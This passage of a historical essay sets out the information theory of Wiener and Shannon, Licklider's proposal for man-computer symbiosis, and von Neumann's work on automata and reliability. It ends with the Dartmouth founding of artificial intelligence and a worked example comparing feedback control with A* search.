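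The word "only" also makes the thesis stronger than the argument supports. The four steps support the view that nobody can run a large society without messages, but they do not establish that ownership, force or the supply of food can be understood as messages. The effect of a message can depend on physical conditions, as when an order to start the turbines produces no electricity because the river is dry.

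### What changed between the editions

In the first edition, the return message had an openly political meaning. The historian Steve Heims quotes the original statement of purpose in his introduction to a 1989 reprint of Wiener's book. Wiener wanted to explain what machines could do in fields that people had thought purely human, and to warn against exploiting those possibilities selfishly. He attacked organisations in which all orders come from above and none return, an ideal he attributed to "many Fascists, Strong Men in Business, and Government". He called the book a protest against this inhuman use of human beings, which explains its title.

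In the 1954 preface Wiener presented the book instead as a study of the influence of Willard Gibbs, the American physicist who made probability fundamental to physics. He also removed most of the criticism of the United States from the closing pages. In those pages he had described the FBI as a political censor and a counterpart to the Soviet secret police, and had called for resistance so that communication could have its proper scope as "the central phenomenon of society".

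Wiener said he revised the book to update it and repair its structure. Heims suspects that the political climate also played a part. In 1954 the government held hearings on whether the physicist Robert Oppenheimer was a security risk, and Heims is not surprised that a publisher would prefer a less pointed book. He offers no letter or other record showing that the publisher asked for changes, and he thinks Wiener, who was busy with other projects, must have agreed to them.

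Wiener's protest of 1950 requires more than the argument about control does. A ruler who hears that everyone has obeyed has received a message in return, and by the second step of that argument he may need nothing more. If the people below him are to have any say, he must also receive messages that question the order.

### Measuring a message

Wiener and Shannon both measured the information in a message by the alternatives it rules out. The unit, usually called the bit, is one decision between two equally likely alternatives, such as heads or tails. Picking one of eight equally likely messages takes three such decisions, because the first cuts the eight to four, the second to two, and the third to one. In general, picking one of *N* equally likely messages takes log₂ *N* bits.

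Messages are rarely equally likely, so Shannon's formula weights each one by its probability *p*:

*H* = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + *p*₃ log₂ *p*₃ + …)

Suppose the dispatcher sends one of eight orders, "carry on as before", half the time and divides the other half evenly among the remaining seven. The usual order then carries 1 bit and each rare one carries 3.8. The average, *H*, is 2.4 bits instead of 3, because the receiver can often guess what is coming. Shannon called this quantity entropy, after a similar formula in physics.

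In *Cybernetics*, Wiener began with measurements. A perfectly exact reading of a length would have endless binary digits and carry an infinite amount of information. Real readings have errors, so only the digits larger than the error carry information. A thermometer that narrows a temperature from a 32-degree range to a 2-degree range cuts the possibilities to a sixteenth and provides 4 bits.

For quantities whose values are not equally likely, Wiener used a curve *f*(*x*) that is high where the probability is concentrated and low where it is thin. His measure is the average of the logarithm of its height:

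information = ∫ *f*(*x*) log₂ *f*(*x*) d*x*

If the probability is spread evenly over a range of width 1, the curve has a height of 1 and the formula gives 0 bits. If it is spread evenly over only 1/8 of that width, the curve has a height of 8 and the formula gives 3 bits. Shannon's version for continuous quantities has a minus sign in front, so it gives −3 bits in the second case.

The signs differ because Shannon's quantity measures how uncertain the receiver is, while Wiener's measures how far the possibilities have narrowed. In the example of the eight equally likely orders, Shannon's measure is 3 bits before an order arrives and 0 afterwards, while Wiener's is −3 before and 0 afterwards. Under both conventions, the order conveys 3 bits. Wiener chose his sign to fit physics, where he treated entropy as a measure of disorganisation and information as its opposite.

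The agreement is easier to see when there is noise. Wiener worked out how much a noisy reading tells an observer about a message when both the message and the noise follow bell-shaped distributions:

information = ½ log₂ ((message variance + noise variance) / noise variance)

The flight-path readings used earlier to illustrate the prediction filter have a variance of 1 for the path and 0.25 for the errors. Each reading taken alone gives about 1.2 bits of information. If the errors are as large as the aircraft's movements, each reading gives half a bit. Shannon's 1948 paper gives the same formula for the maximum information that a channel with this kind of noise can carry per reading.

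In a footnote to the integral formula in *Cybernetics*, Wiener says he used "a personal communication of J. von Neumann", but he does not explain what von Neumann had told him. He credited three people with reaching the general idea of measuring information in decisions at about the same time: the statistician R. A. Fisher, through his interest in statistical theory; Shannon, through his interest in codes; and himself, through his work on noise in electrical filters. In 1954 Wiener wrote that the subject had grown from a few ideas shared by Shannon, Warren Weaver and himself. The footnote is good evidence that von Neumann contributed to the mathematics of information, but not that he accepted Wiener's thesis about society.

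### What "done" leaves out

The measure can show how much control a reply gives. Suppose the dispatcher sends one of eight equally likely orders, each for a different sluice gate, and the station answers only "done" or "not done". The order carries 3 bits, while the answer carries at most 1 bit, and carries that much only if both replies are equally likely. If the station completes 95 of every 100 orders, the answer carries less than 0.3 bits on average, because the dispatcher already expects to hear "done".

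Suppose a fault on the line changes the order for gate 3 into the order for gate 5. The station opens gate 5 and answers "done". The dispatcher would have received the same answer if gate 3 had opened, so he cannot tell from it which of the eight orders the station carried out. He can treat "done" as confirmation that gate 3 opened only if he already trusts the line.

The station could instead name the order it has carried out, or answer "none". With nine possible answers, each reply can carry up to 3.2 bits, and the dispatcher would notice the mistake at once. But if the station only repeats the order it received, he still doesn't know what the gate did. As with the lift door, the answer has to come from something that senses the gate's position.

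In *Cybernetics*, Wiener stated that no operation on a message can increase its information on average, and that an operation loses information if it gives several different cases the same value. He compared this principle to the second law of thermodynamics. The message "Done", for example, loses information because it gives eight different outcomes the same value. Ashby later used this way of counting outcomes in a law about what any regulator must be able to do.

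### Whether information includes meaning

The number of bits in a message does not depend on its meaning. "Shut the station down" and "open gate 3 by one centimetre" each carry 3 bits if they are two of eight equally likely orders, even though the first may black out a town and the second may go unnoticed. Shannon wrote in 1948 that the meaning of messages was irrelevant to the engineering problem, which was to reproduce at one point the message selected at another.

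Wiener was less careful when he illustrated the rule that improbable messages carry more information by remarking that clichés are less illuminating than great poems. Scrambling the letters of a great poem would make it even less probable, but nobody would learn more from reading it.

MacKay, whose talk had started the dispute at the 1951 Macy conference, wanted a theory that also covered meaning. He took the meaning of a message to be its effect on what the receiver is ready to do. The same signal can therefore select different responses in different receivers. "The sluice is open" prepares the dispatcher to expect more power and an angler downstream to get off the rocks.

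The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a guest at the last Macy conference, objected that people were applying the engineers' theorems in fields where "information" meant the content of a statement. He and the philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed a separate measure in 1952. It counts the states of the world that a statement rules out, whatever signals carry the statement. Three gates that can each be open or shut have eight possible states. If these are equally likely, "gate 1 is open", which rules out four, has 1 bit of content, and "all three gates are open", which rules out seven, has 3 bits. Bar-Hillel and Carnap accepted the odd result that a contradiction has more content than any statement that could be true, since "gate 1 is both open and shut" rules out all eight states.

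Wiener's own answer, in the chapter on language, is closer to MacKay's. The information on the telephone line is the most that the station could receive, and some is lost whenever equipment translates the signal from one form to another. Wiener counted as meaningful the part that gets through the line and the receiving equipment and sets off an action. He thought of the receiver as a filter at the end of the line. A trained musician and an untrained listener hear nearly the same sounds at a concert, but the untrained listener lacks the mental organisation that would let the structure of the music through.

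Wiener divided human language in the same way, into sound, meaning and behaviour. One can imitate English by stringing words together according to how often each pair or triplet occurs. The result sounds persuasively like English but is nonsense. A learned foreigner may have the opposite trouble, making perfect sense in a strong accent. Wiener thought it possible in theory to measure information at the levels of meaning and behaviour, but he gave no formula and admitted that it would be harder than for sound.

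This account answers part of the objection. Unlike a count of bits on the line, it explains why the same signal can mean a great deal to one receiver and nothing to another. But it does not explain mistakes well. The garbled order that opened gate 5 got through the line and the receiving equipment and set off an action, so it meets Wiener's test as well as a correct order would. Calling it a misunderstanding requires referring to what the dispatcher intended, and Wiener's definition mentions only the receiver.

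The third step of Wiener's argument is also weaker if meaning depends on the organisation of the receiver, because it then matters a good deal whether an order goes to a person or a machine. Wiener wrote that people take in language idea by idea and can interpret it using the whole of their past experience. His power station had eight or eighty prepared responses and no past experience to draw on. The exchange may look the same to the sender in both cases, but a vague order that would be enough for an experienced engineer would produce no response at the station, or the wrong one.

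### Licklider's working day

The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider made that difference between receivers his subject. He had spoken at the 1950 Macy conference on how badly speech can be distorted before listeners stop understanding it. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) proposed that people and computers should work together so closely that they would think in a way neither could alone. He took the word "symbiosis" from biology. His example was a kind of fig tree that can reproduce only with the help of a particular insect, whose larvae can feed only inside the fig.

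His evidence that people needed such a partner came from observing his own work. In the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to record what he did during working hours, but found that he was mainly keeping records and cut the project down. He estimated that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once wanted to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech in noise. No two experimenters had defined the speech-to-noise ratio in the same way, so he spent several hours calculating to make the results comparable. He then needed only a few seconds to see what he wanted to know. He was also embarrassed to notice that he often chose problems because the clerical work was manageable.

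If a computer had done all the preparation and taken none of his time, Licklider could have done between six and seven times as much thinking in the same hours. That is an upper limit, because some of his preparation was explaining to an assistant how to plot graphs, and a computer would need instructions too. The line between preparing and thinking is also partly a matter of judgement, since a person may notice something while plotting points by hand. The record covers only Licklider, who called the sample inadequate and hoped that he was not typical. It is useful as a description of a problem, but its figure of 85 per cent is not a measurement of technical work in general.

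### Who does what

Licklider based his division of labour on a comparison that borrows heavily from communication engineering. He described people as "noisy, narrow-band devices" with many channels working at once, and computers as fast and accurate but limited to one or a few elementary operations at a time. Human languages are redundant and use 20 to 60 elementary symbols, while computers generally use two. By Shannon's measure, a symbol from the human set could carry about 4 to 6 bits if all were equally likely, compared with 1 bit for a computer's, but redundancy lowers the human figure.

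In the partnership Licklider expected, people would set the goals, ask the questions, propose hypotheses and judge the results. They would also deal with very unlikely events, which he considered one of the operator's most important jobs in existing systems because there are so many kinds of these events that one or another may well occur. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, run simulations and draw graphs. It could make elementary evaluations of a plan where there was enough evidence for a formal statistical analysis. It would also do some diagnosis and pattern recognition, but in a clearly secondary role.

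The computers of 1960 were impractical for this kind of cooperation, mainly because messages took too long to go back and forth. Licklider imagined a commander trying to direct a battle with one. The commander formulates his problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. Next week the computer takes 5 minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to calculate the answer. It prints 20 feet of numbers, which only suggest a tactic to explore in another simulation. A faster processor would save him less than six minutes. Licklider wanted many users to share one machine so that each could afford immediate answers.

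He also wanted the person and the computer to write on the same surface. When someone drew a symbol by hand, the computer would immediately display, in the same place, the printed character it took the symbol to be. This solves the dispatcher's problem with "done", because the person sees how the machine has read each part of the message and can correct a misreading before it has any effect.

### Goals instead of steps

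Licklider mentioned Wiener once, in a passage about instructions, and listed none of his works among the references. He wrote that few people leave Boston for Los Angeles with every turn written down. Instead, "to paraphrase Wiener", they keep trying to decrease the amount by which they are not yet in the smog. The joke adapts Wiener's description of picking up a cigar, in which the amount by which he has not yet picked it up becomes a new order to his muscles.

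Licklider took from this the idea of guiding action by how far it still is from a goal, and used it to draw a contrast that Wiener had played down. He wrote that instructions to people specify goals, while instructions to computers specify courses, meaning each step and its order. Wiener saw no essential difference between giving an order to a machine and giving one to a person. Each man was right about the machines he had in mind. A thermostat can be given a goal, such as a temperature, without a list of steps, but it can be given only that kind of goal. A computer of 1960 could do a far wider range of things, so someone had to spell out which of them to do.

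Licklider saw two ways to let people give computers goals. The first was to write problem-solving or self-organising programs that would devise their own procedures for reaching a stated goal. He thought the early work was promising but had not yet produced important results, only "demonstration in principle". The second was to store many ready-made routines that a person could call up by name and join together like words in a sentence. This seemed easier to him, but programmers had neglected it because no existing computer could have made good use of such a language.

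Licklider also changed the content of the exchange. Wiener's dispatcher knows what he wants before he sends a message, and he learns from the reply whether he has got it. Licklider was more interested in people who do not yet know what to ask. He wanted the computer to expose flaws in their reasoning while they were still formulating the problem, so that its reply might change their goal.

Licklider did not expect the partnership between people and computers to last. He conceded that machines would eventually surpass the brain in most of its functions, and wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years". An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much military thinking by themselves before 1980. Licklider estimated that this left about 5 years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, but added that the 15 might be 10 or 500.

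## Von Neumann's automata and where he differed from Wiener

Wiener explained people and machines in terms of the messages that pass between them. Von Neumann began with the smallest parts of a machine and asked how they could combine into something that calculates, reproduces, or keeps working when some parts fail. He called such a device an automaton, whether people built it or it grew. An automaton's next state and output follow from its present state and input, so the term covers a thermostat, a computer and, as a working assumption, a nervous system.

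### The nerve cell as a switch

Von Neumann took his basic part, the on-or-off nerve cell, from the 1943 paper by McCulloch and Pitts. Von Neumann, in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture he gave in September 1948, set out a simple version of the rule. Some of the cell's inputs excite it and others inhibit it, and it has a threshold of 1 or 2. It fires one time step later if the number of active exciting inputs reaches the threshold and no inhibiting input is active. Three arrangements give the basic operations of logic:

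- With two exciting inputs and a threshold of 2, the cell fires for "*a* and *b*".
- With two exciting inputs and a threshold of 1, it fires for "*a* or *b*".
- With *a* exciting, *b* inhibiting and a threshold of 1, it fires for "*a* and not *b*".

No single cell of this kind can control a staircase lamp that should be lit when exactly one of two switches is up, but three cells can. One fires when switch *a* is up and switch *b* is not, another fires when *b* is up and *a* is not, and a third, with a threshold of 1, lights the lamp if either fires. If both switches are up, each inhibits the cell that the other excites, and the lamp stays off. The lamp responds two steps after the switches change.

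A cell can also send its output back to its own input. If its threshold is 1, a single pulse makes it fire forever, and this firing records that the pulse arrived. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, von Neumann (1952) called such loops "feedback". They have no goal and correct no error, unlike the negative feedback with which Wiener and his colleagues had explained purpose.

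In his 1945 report on the EDVAC computer, von Neumann used these idealised cells to describe the machine's logic. Communications of the ACM explains that his "neurons" were what engineers now call gates. Vacuum tubes would do the switching, but the notation let him work out the logic before anyone had settled the electronics. He also compared the machine's input and output units to sensory and motor nerves. Using a simplified model of the brain to design a machine did not commit him to that model as an account of the brain.

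### The letter of November 1946

On 29 November 1946, before a meeting with Wiener, von Neumann wrote to him that the brain was the wrong place to start. He compared studying the brain with the techniques of neurology to studying the ENIAC, a 30-ton electronic computer, with no instrument smaller than about two feet across and "no methods of intervention more delicate than playing with a fire hose" (quoted in Lamm, *Theoreticians as Professional Outsiders*). He proposed that they instead try to understand viruses and bacteriophages (the viruses that infect bacteria) completely, since these are simpler than a cell but still reproduce.

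Numerico's *The New Machine* also quotes von Neumann's argument in the letter that the neuron being a cell is no reason to study only many-celled organisms. The neuron is a late and highly specialised product of evolution, and he expected to learn more from an earlier stage.

Numerico takes the letter to mean that von Neumann doubted any automaton could emulate a nervous system, and she contrasts this with Wiener's view that nervous systems and automatic machines are fundamentally alike. The passages she quotes show a narrower doubt, about complexity and where to begin. In 1948 von Neumann said that a network of idealised cells could in principle carry out any function that someone could describe completely. According to Numerico, the meeting did not settle the matter. Von Neumann then worked on self-reproduction, while Wiener continued to study the nervous system.

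### Organisms as mixed machines

Von Neumann told the psychologists and physiologists at his 1948 lecture that the study of an organism has two parts. Physiologists can find out what its elements are and how each one works. A mathematician can treat the elements as black boxes with fixed responses and study what they do in combination. Von Neumann warned that the black-box method is a poor way to check the assumptions about the elements.

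Lamm points out that Wiener, Rosenblueth and Bigelow had treated the whole animal or machine as a black box, whereas von Neumann treated the parts as black boxes and wanted to study how they were organised.

Von Neumann thought organisms were partly digital and partly analogue. A nerve impulse is either present or absent, but much of what happens in the body depends on the chemistry of the blood, which varies continuously. His example was the control of blood pressure. A nerve signals the pressure in separate impulses, further impulses make muscles contract, and the contraction changes the flow of blood, which changes the pressure at the nerve. This loop is negative feedback, and the signal in it changes from digital to analogue and back.

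The nerve signals the pressure by how often it fires. Under high pressure it might fire every 8 milliseconds, or 125 times a second, and under a lower pressure every 14 milliseconds, or about 71 times a second. This code is inefficient, because counting to a million takes a million pulses but only about 20 binary digits. But missing one pulse changes the count by only one, whereas an error in the first binary digit changes it by about half a million.

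Von Neumann conceded that even the neuron is a continuous device underneath, since it responds in proportion to a stimulus too weak to make it fire. He added that the same is true of a vacuum tube, which engineers call a switch because it works as one in normal use. For the rest of the lecture he treated organisms as if they were purely digital, and he said that this was a simplification.

Von Neumann also explained why McCulloch and Pitts had not solved the problem of the brain. Their theorem covers any behaviour that can be described completely and unambiguously in words. Someone could describe how to recognise a triangle, then add triangles with curved or broken sides, or triangles marked only by shading. But the list grows longer and its limits become vague, and triangles are a tiny part of what people see as similar. Von Neumann suspected that the simplest description of visual similarity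 might be the wiring of the visual brain itself. When Ralph Gerard asked about this limitation, von Neumann answered that a network designed from a verbal description might be too large for the physical universe.

### A machine that builds its own copy

It seems that a machine should only be able to build things simpler than itself, because it has to contain a description of the product as well as the means of building it. Organisms nevertheless produce offspring as complex as themselves. Von Neumann imagined a machine in a reservoir where about a dozen kinds of elementary part float in large numbers. It has a builder that can construct anything from a description, a copier that can duplicate any description, and a controller. Reproduction then takes three steps:

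1. The controller has the builder construct whatever the description specifies.
2. The controller has the copier duplicate the description.
3. The controller inserts the duplicate into the new machine and releases it.

If the description specifies a builder, a copier and a controller, the new machine is identical to its parent and carries the same description. The parent uses the description once as instructions and once as an object to copy, so the description does not have to include a description of itself, which would have to include another, and so on without end.

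Von Neumann compared the description to a gene and a change in it to a mutation. If the description also specifies some extra device, a change to that part alters the device but not the machine's ability to reproduce. He concluded that machines below some minimum level of complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines that are equally complex or more complex.

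Von Neumann's machine shows that self-reproduction involves no contradiction, but it explains living things less well. The neurophysiologist John Eccles, whom Lamm quotes, called it a "mere caricature of reproduction" because someone has to design the machine and insert the first instructions. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg wrote to von Neumann in 1955, hoping to learn the minimum information needed for self-reproduction. He wanted to know how simple chemical processes could have developed into such a system, but von Neumann's machine starts with the system already complete.

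### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Computers in 1948 depended on long chains of steps, and one mistake could ruin the result. Von Neumann estimated that a fast machine might need 10¹² operations for a typical problem, while an excellent telephone relay failed about once in 10⁹ operations. Organisms keep working when some parts fail, and make repairs at leisure. Engineers instead made every error as conspicuous as possible so that they could stop the machine and find the fault. Von Neumann called this "overcaution, generated by ignorance".

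A second machine could check the first for errors, but nothing would check the second. In the discussion after the lecture, von Neumann suggested using three machines that compare results after every operation and continue with the majority result. If each machine errs once in 10¹⁰ operations, a single machine makes about 100 errors in a problem of 10¹² operations, while the three together have about one chance in 33 million of failing. The calculation assumed that the comparison itself never goes wrong.

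Von Neumann dropped that assumption in his 1952 lectures at the California Institute of Technology. He gave every component the same chance of error, ε, including the one that takes the vote. Suppose first that three copies each err independently with probability 0.01 and the voter is perfect. The result is wrong only if at least two copies are wrong:

3 × 0.01² − 2 × 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

Now let the voter also err with probability 0.01. The result is wrong if the voter works and the majority is wrong, or if the voter fails and the majority is right:

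0.99 × 0.0003 + 0.01 × 0.9997 ≈ 0.0103

This is slightly worse than using one copy with no vote. Voting helps when the copies are less reliable than the voter. If each copy is a long calculation that goes wrong 10% of the time, one vote reduces the error to 3.7%. A second vote, among three such results, reduces it to 1.4%, but more rounds cannot bring it below about 1.03%. If ε is one sixth or more, repeated voting gradually makes the output no better than a coin toss.

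Von Neumann proved that a designer can rebuild any network without loops this way and keep its errors bounded, provided ε is below 0.73%. But each additional step in the longest chain roughly triples the number of parts, so a chain of ten steps needs about 59,000 parts. He called the method impractical.

The error cannot fall below ε because a single part produces the final answer. Von Neumann avoided relying on a single final part by sending each message along a bundle of parallel lines, a technique he called multiplexing. With 100 lines and a tolerance of 10%, at least 90 active lines mean "yes", at most 10 mean "no", and anything in between counts as a malfunction.

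The machine operates on whole bundles, and errors can build up because a bundle that combines two others may contain the errors of both. Each operation therefore needs a restoring stage after it, which works like an amplifier for a weak signal. This stage splits every line into three, shuffles all the lines, and gives each group of three to its own majority voter. It shuffles them because three lines from the same source would all be wrong together.

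If 20% of the lines are wrong at the start, von Neumann's formulas give the following shares after each restoring stage:

| Restoring stages | Perfect voters | Voters that err 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 10.4% | 11.2% |
| 2 | 3.0% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 0.27% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 0.002% | 1.1% |

With imperfect voters, about 1% of the lines are wrong at any moment, but the message can still be read correctly because it depends on the whole bundle. If each of 100 lines is wrong independently with probability 0.0103, the chance that more than ten are wrong is less than one in 100 million. Adding lines makes that chance even smaller. However, a machine that performs many operations needs much larger bundles, because each operation is another chance to fail. And if a single wire has to deliver the final answer, that wire's error rate again limits how reliable the result can be.

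Von Neumann called his treatment of error unsatisfactory and hoped that a theory modelled on thermodynamics would replace it. McCulloch, in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units*, recalled that von Neumann was also unhappy with the result because, to get acceptable reliability, he had to assume better neurons than he could expect in a real brain. His proof therefore shows that redundancy can work, but not that the brain uses this kind of redundancy.

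### The computer and the brain

Von Neumann was due to give the Silliman Lectures at Yale in the spring of 1956, but he was too ill. According to MacTutor's *Von Neumann Silliman lectures*, the unfinished manuscript appeared in May 1958 as *The Computer and the Brain*, with a preface by his wife, Klara.

He had already compared the hardware of computers and brains in 1948. A vacuum tube had about a billion times the volume of a nerve cell and used about a billion times the energy, but it could switch a few thousand times as fast. The largest computers had some 20,000 switches, and the brain perhaps 10 billion neurons. In the book, he concluded from such figures that the brain must do a great many things at once, while a computer does fewer things in a long sequence.

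Von Neumann's most important comparison between brains and computers was of their precision. A nerve that signals by its rate of firing can convey a quantity to about two or three decimal digits, while computers worked with ten or twelve. The 1948 discussion shows why computers needed so many. In a calculation with 100 million multiplications, random rounding errors add up to about 10,000 times the error in one step. Even a final answer correct only to 10% therefore needs at least five digits at every step, and usually eight to ten, which is more than a brain working to three digits could provide.

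Von Neumann inferred that the brain calculates differently from computers, using shorter chains of steps and messages that depend on statistical features such as pulse frequency. He suggested that the logic and mathematics people write down form a secondary language, built on a primary one that the nervous system uses and that may look quite different. He had begun by treating neurons as logic switches and ended closer to Wiener's statistical approach.

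### Logic or feedback

Von Neumann (1949) reviewed Wiener's *Cybernetics or Control and Communication in the Animal and the Machine* and praised its brilliance and originality. He agreed that science would turn increasingly from energy to "structure, organization, information, and control", and he thought this might be the first book to give the subject due emphasis.

His main reservation was about feedback. He wrote that several students of the subject would feel Wiener had overemphasised it, though he excused some exaggeration in such a fresh approach. He objected to parts of the mathematics of randomness and wanted more references to older work on feedback. He also traced the link between entropy and information back through Leo Szilard and others to Ludwig Boltzmann, and included his own 1932 work on quantum mechanics in that history.

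These reservations reflect what each man wanted to explain. Wiener wanted to know how an animal or machine keeps to a goal as its surroundings change, so he needed feedback and the statistics of messages. Von Neumann wanted to know what an arrangement of parts can do at all, which is a question of logic.

The contrast is easy to overstate, because both men needed probability, Wiener to handle signals mixed with noise and von Neumann to handle unreliable parts. Von Neumann found ordinary logic inadequate because it treats proofs of any finite length as equally good, whereas an automaton has to finish in time and its parts sometimes fail. He wanted a logic that counted steps and allowed for errors, and he expected it to resemble thermodynamics.

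Wiener and von Neumann also treated purpose differently. In a 1954 lecture that Lamm describes, von Neumann pointed out that physicists can state the laws of mechanics in two ways. One calculates a body's motion from moment to moment by Newton's laws. The other considers whole paths and selects the one that minimizes a quantity called the action. The second sounds purposeful, but the two are mathematically equivalent. Von Neumann concluded that only mathematics can show when the difference between cause and purpose is meaningful. The equivalence does not undermine Wiener's account, which was also fully causal, but it does not explain how a torpedo differs from a falling stone.

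### The perfect opponent

In 1944 von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, a player following the theory chooses the strategy with the best guaranteed result against an opponent who makes no mistakes. In *Cybernetics* Wiener called this picture of a completely intelligent and ruthless player a distortion of the facts. He argued that real players have habits and limits, and that a good player learns them from a record of past play.

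In a simple game, two players each show a coin, and the first wins a dollar if the coins match and loses a dollar if they differ. Von Neumann advises the first player to show heads or tails at random, half the time each. No opponent can then beat him on average, but he cannot win on average either, even against someone who shows heads 70% of the time. If he notices this habit, he can win an average of 40 cents a game by always showing heads. But if the opponent notices and switches to tails, the first player loses a dollar every time.

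Wiener was right that most people do not play like the perfect opponent in von Neumann's game theory. This does not refute the theory, which describes what a player can guarantee without knowing anything about the opponent. A player who learns from an opponent's past moves can win more, but only while the opponent keeps behaving the same way. Wiener's predictor relied on a similar assumption about aircraft, and he had told his sponsors that it would not work against deliberate evasion. Von Neumann's theory applies to that kind of problem, where a pilot dodges because he expects the gunner to predict his movements.

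Von Neumann's review mentioned the discussion of games only in passing and did not answer the criticism. He did address learning in the 1952 lectures, where he designed a network that starts to predict signal *b* after signal *a* once it has counted 256 cases without an exception, and stops after 64 exceptions in a row. He described an earlier version of the device as learning in "the crudest and most inefficient way".

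### Opposite choices about military work

In December 1946, a few weeks after von Neumann's letter about viruses, Wiener wrote a letter refusing to help with military research, and the *Atlantic Monthly* published it in 1947. He argued that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki a scientist who worked with the military would put unlimited power in the hands of the people he was least inclined to trust. Von Neumann was meanwhile advising the Navy and the Air Force, and in 1955 he joined the Atomic Energy Commission. Steve Heims made this contrast the theme of his 1980 joint biography of the two men, subtitled *From Mathematics to the Technologies of Life and Death*.

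Wiener and von Neumann made different choices, but those choices do not explain why their theories differed. Wiener's ideas about feedback grew out of his wartime work on systems for aiming guns, whereas no government agency funded von Neumann's research on automata, as Numerico notes.

A book about two men also tends to present them as opposites. Lamm began with a similar contrast between their scientific methods but found it less clear on reflection, since both men promoted the same ideas, often together. Lamm mentions some mutual dislike, whereas Numerico thinks von Neumann continued to hold Wiener in high regard. The 1949 review supports Numerico, at least with respect to Wiener's work.

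### How much belongs to both men

Von Neumann's texts support half of the idea of "information exchange between human and machine", namely that one set of terms can describe both. In 1952 he applied Shannon's measure of information to the lines in his networks. *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, the posthumous edition of his work on the subject, includes lectures titled "Rigorous Theories of Control and Information" and "Statistical Theories of Information". He also compared machines with nervous systems throughout his work. The claim therefore belongs to him as well as to Wiener, though not to them alone. Aspray (1985), in *Scientific Conceptualization of Information*, also covers McCulloch, Pitts, Shannon and Turing.

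The idea of information exchange between people and machines is Wiener's. In von Neumann's main writings on automata, signals travel between the parts of one machine. When he described Alan Turing's theoretical computer in 1948, he let "the whole outside world consist of a long paper tape". Someone marks an instruction on the tape, and the machine writes digits on the rest of it. Wiener's dispatcher reads a report from the machine and changes the next order, but nobody does this in von Neumann's description. Von Neumann also did not argue that such messages hold a society together, and he gave Wiener's remarks on society only one sentence in his review of *Cybernetics*.

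Von Neumann came closest to Wiener's subject in discussing faults. When a computer of 1948 signalled an error, a person found the bad part and replaced it. This was an exchange between a machine and a person, but he saw the need for outside help as a weakness of the machines. He hoped that a better theory would lead to automata that, like organisms, could deal with their own errors.

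## Why artificial intelligence became a field apart from cybernetics

In August 1955, while von Neumann was preparing his lectures on the computer and the brain, four researchers completed a proposal to study what they called "artificial intelligence". John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky were young mathematicians, Nathaniel Rochester designed computers at IBM, and Claude Shannon had already published his theory of information. They asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for about ten people to work at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956, and the foundation gave them $7,500.

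### The Dartmouth proposal

The proposal rested on the conjecture that people could, at least in theory, describe learning and every other part of intelligence exactly enough for a machine to imitate them. The four men wanted to find out how machines could use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. Von Neumann's 1948 doubts about describing visual similarity suggest that some descriptions may be too long for anyone to write as a program, though they do not refute the conjecture.

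Much of the plan for the Dartmouth meeting overlapped with cybernetics. The proposed topics included networks of artificial neurons. Shannon planned to apply information theory to computers and models of the brain, and mentioned von Neumann's problem of getting reliable results from unreliable parts. Minsky described a machine that would learn by trial and error. According to *Intelligence is not Artificial*, a history on a personal website, McCulloch, Ashby and Bigelow attended the meeting, but Wiener did not.

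McCarthy explained the new name much later, in his review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, a book of essays about the field. He wrote that one of his reasons was "to escape association with 'cybernetics'". Its concentration on analogue feedback seemed misguided to him, and he also wanted to avoid either accepting Wiener "as a guru" or arguing with him.

This evidence is first-hand, but it comes from a 1988 draft, McCarthy's *Review of The Question of Artificial Intelligence by Bloomfield*, written 33 years after the proposal. McCarthy was also replying to a historian who he thought had invented influences on him, so he had a motive to stress his distance from earlier work. His description of cybernetics fits Wiener's servomechanisms better than McCulloch's model neurons, which were either on or off. Minsky told McCarthy that he had disagreed with Wiener and von Neumann, but he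 acknowledged the influence of McCulloch and Pitts.

McCarthy also saw a difference in method. He wrote that the Dartmouth meeting was the first to emphasise publicly that the way to make machines intelligent was to program computers instead of building special machines. He said that Wiener, McCulloch, Ashby, MacKay and, surprisingly, von Neumann had not thought in those terms. Alan Turing had made the point in a 1950 article, but when McCarthy later asked a panel of AI pioneers whether they had read it early in their work, none had. McCarthy admitted that his and Minsky's earlier work had not assumed programmable computers either.

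The new field also narrowed what counted as thinking. An article in *Communications of the ACM* contrasts this narrower view with Edmund Berkeley's popular book *Giant Brains* (1949), in which any computer was a thinking machine because it handled information and controlled the order of its own operations. Herbert Simon, who attended the Dartmouth meeting, believed that a computer was thinking when it proved a theorem but not when it solved a differential equation numerically, a standard that would also exclude Wiener's predictor.

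### Feedback and search on the same task

Suppose a small vehicle has to reach a point four squares to the east on a floor marked out in squares. It can move one square at a time north, south, east or west. A wall three squares long runs north to south across the direct route, centered two squares east of the start.

A simple feedback device measures its distance from the goal and makes any move that reduces that distance. It moves one square east and reaches a wall. Every possible move would now increase the distance, so it stays where it is.

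A symbolic program works on a description of the floor before the vehicle moves. In 1968 Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published a method called A*, which they had developed for a robot named Shakey. For each partial route, the program adds the moves made so far to an estimate of the moves remaining, and it always extends the route with the lowest total. Here the estimate is the number of moves that would remain if there were no wall. One of the shortest routes goes round the northern end:

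| Position | Moves so far | Estimated moves remaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Against the wall | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| One square north | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Two squares north | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Level with the wall, past its end | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Goal | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The program selects two moves that take the vehicle further from the goal because, according to the description, they lead around the wall. Since the estimate is never too high, the first complete route the program selects is as short as any other.

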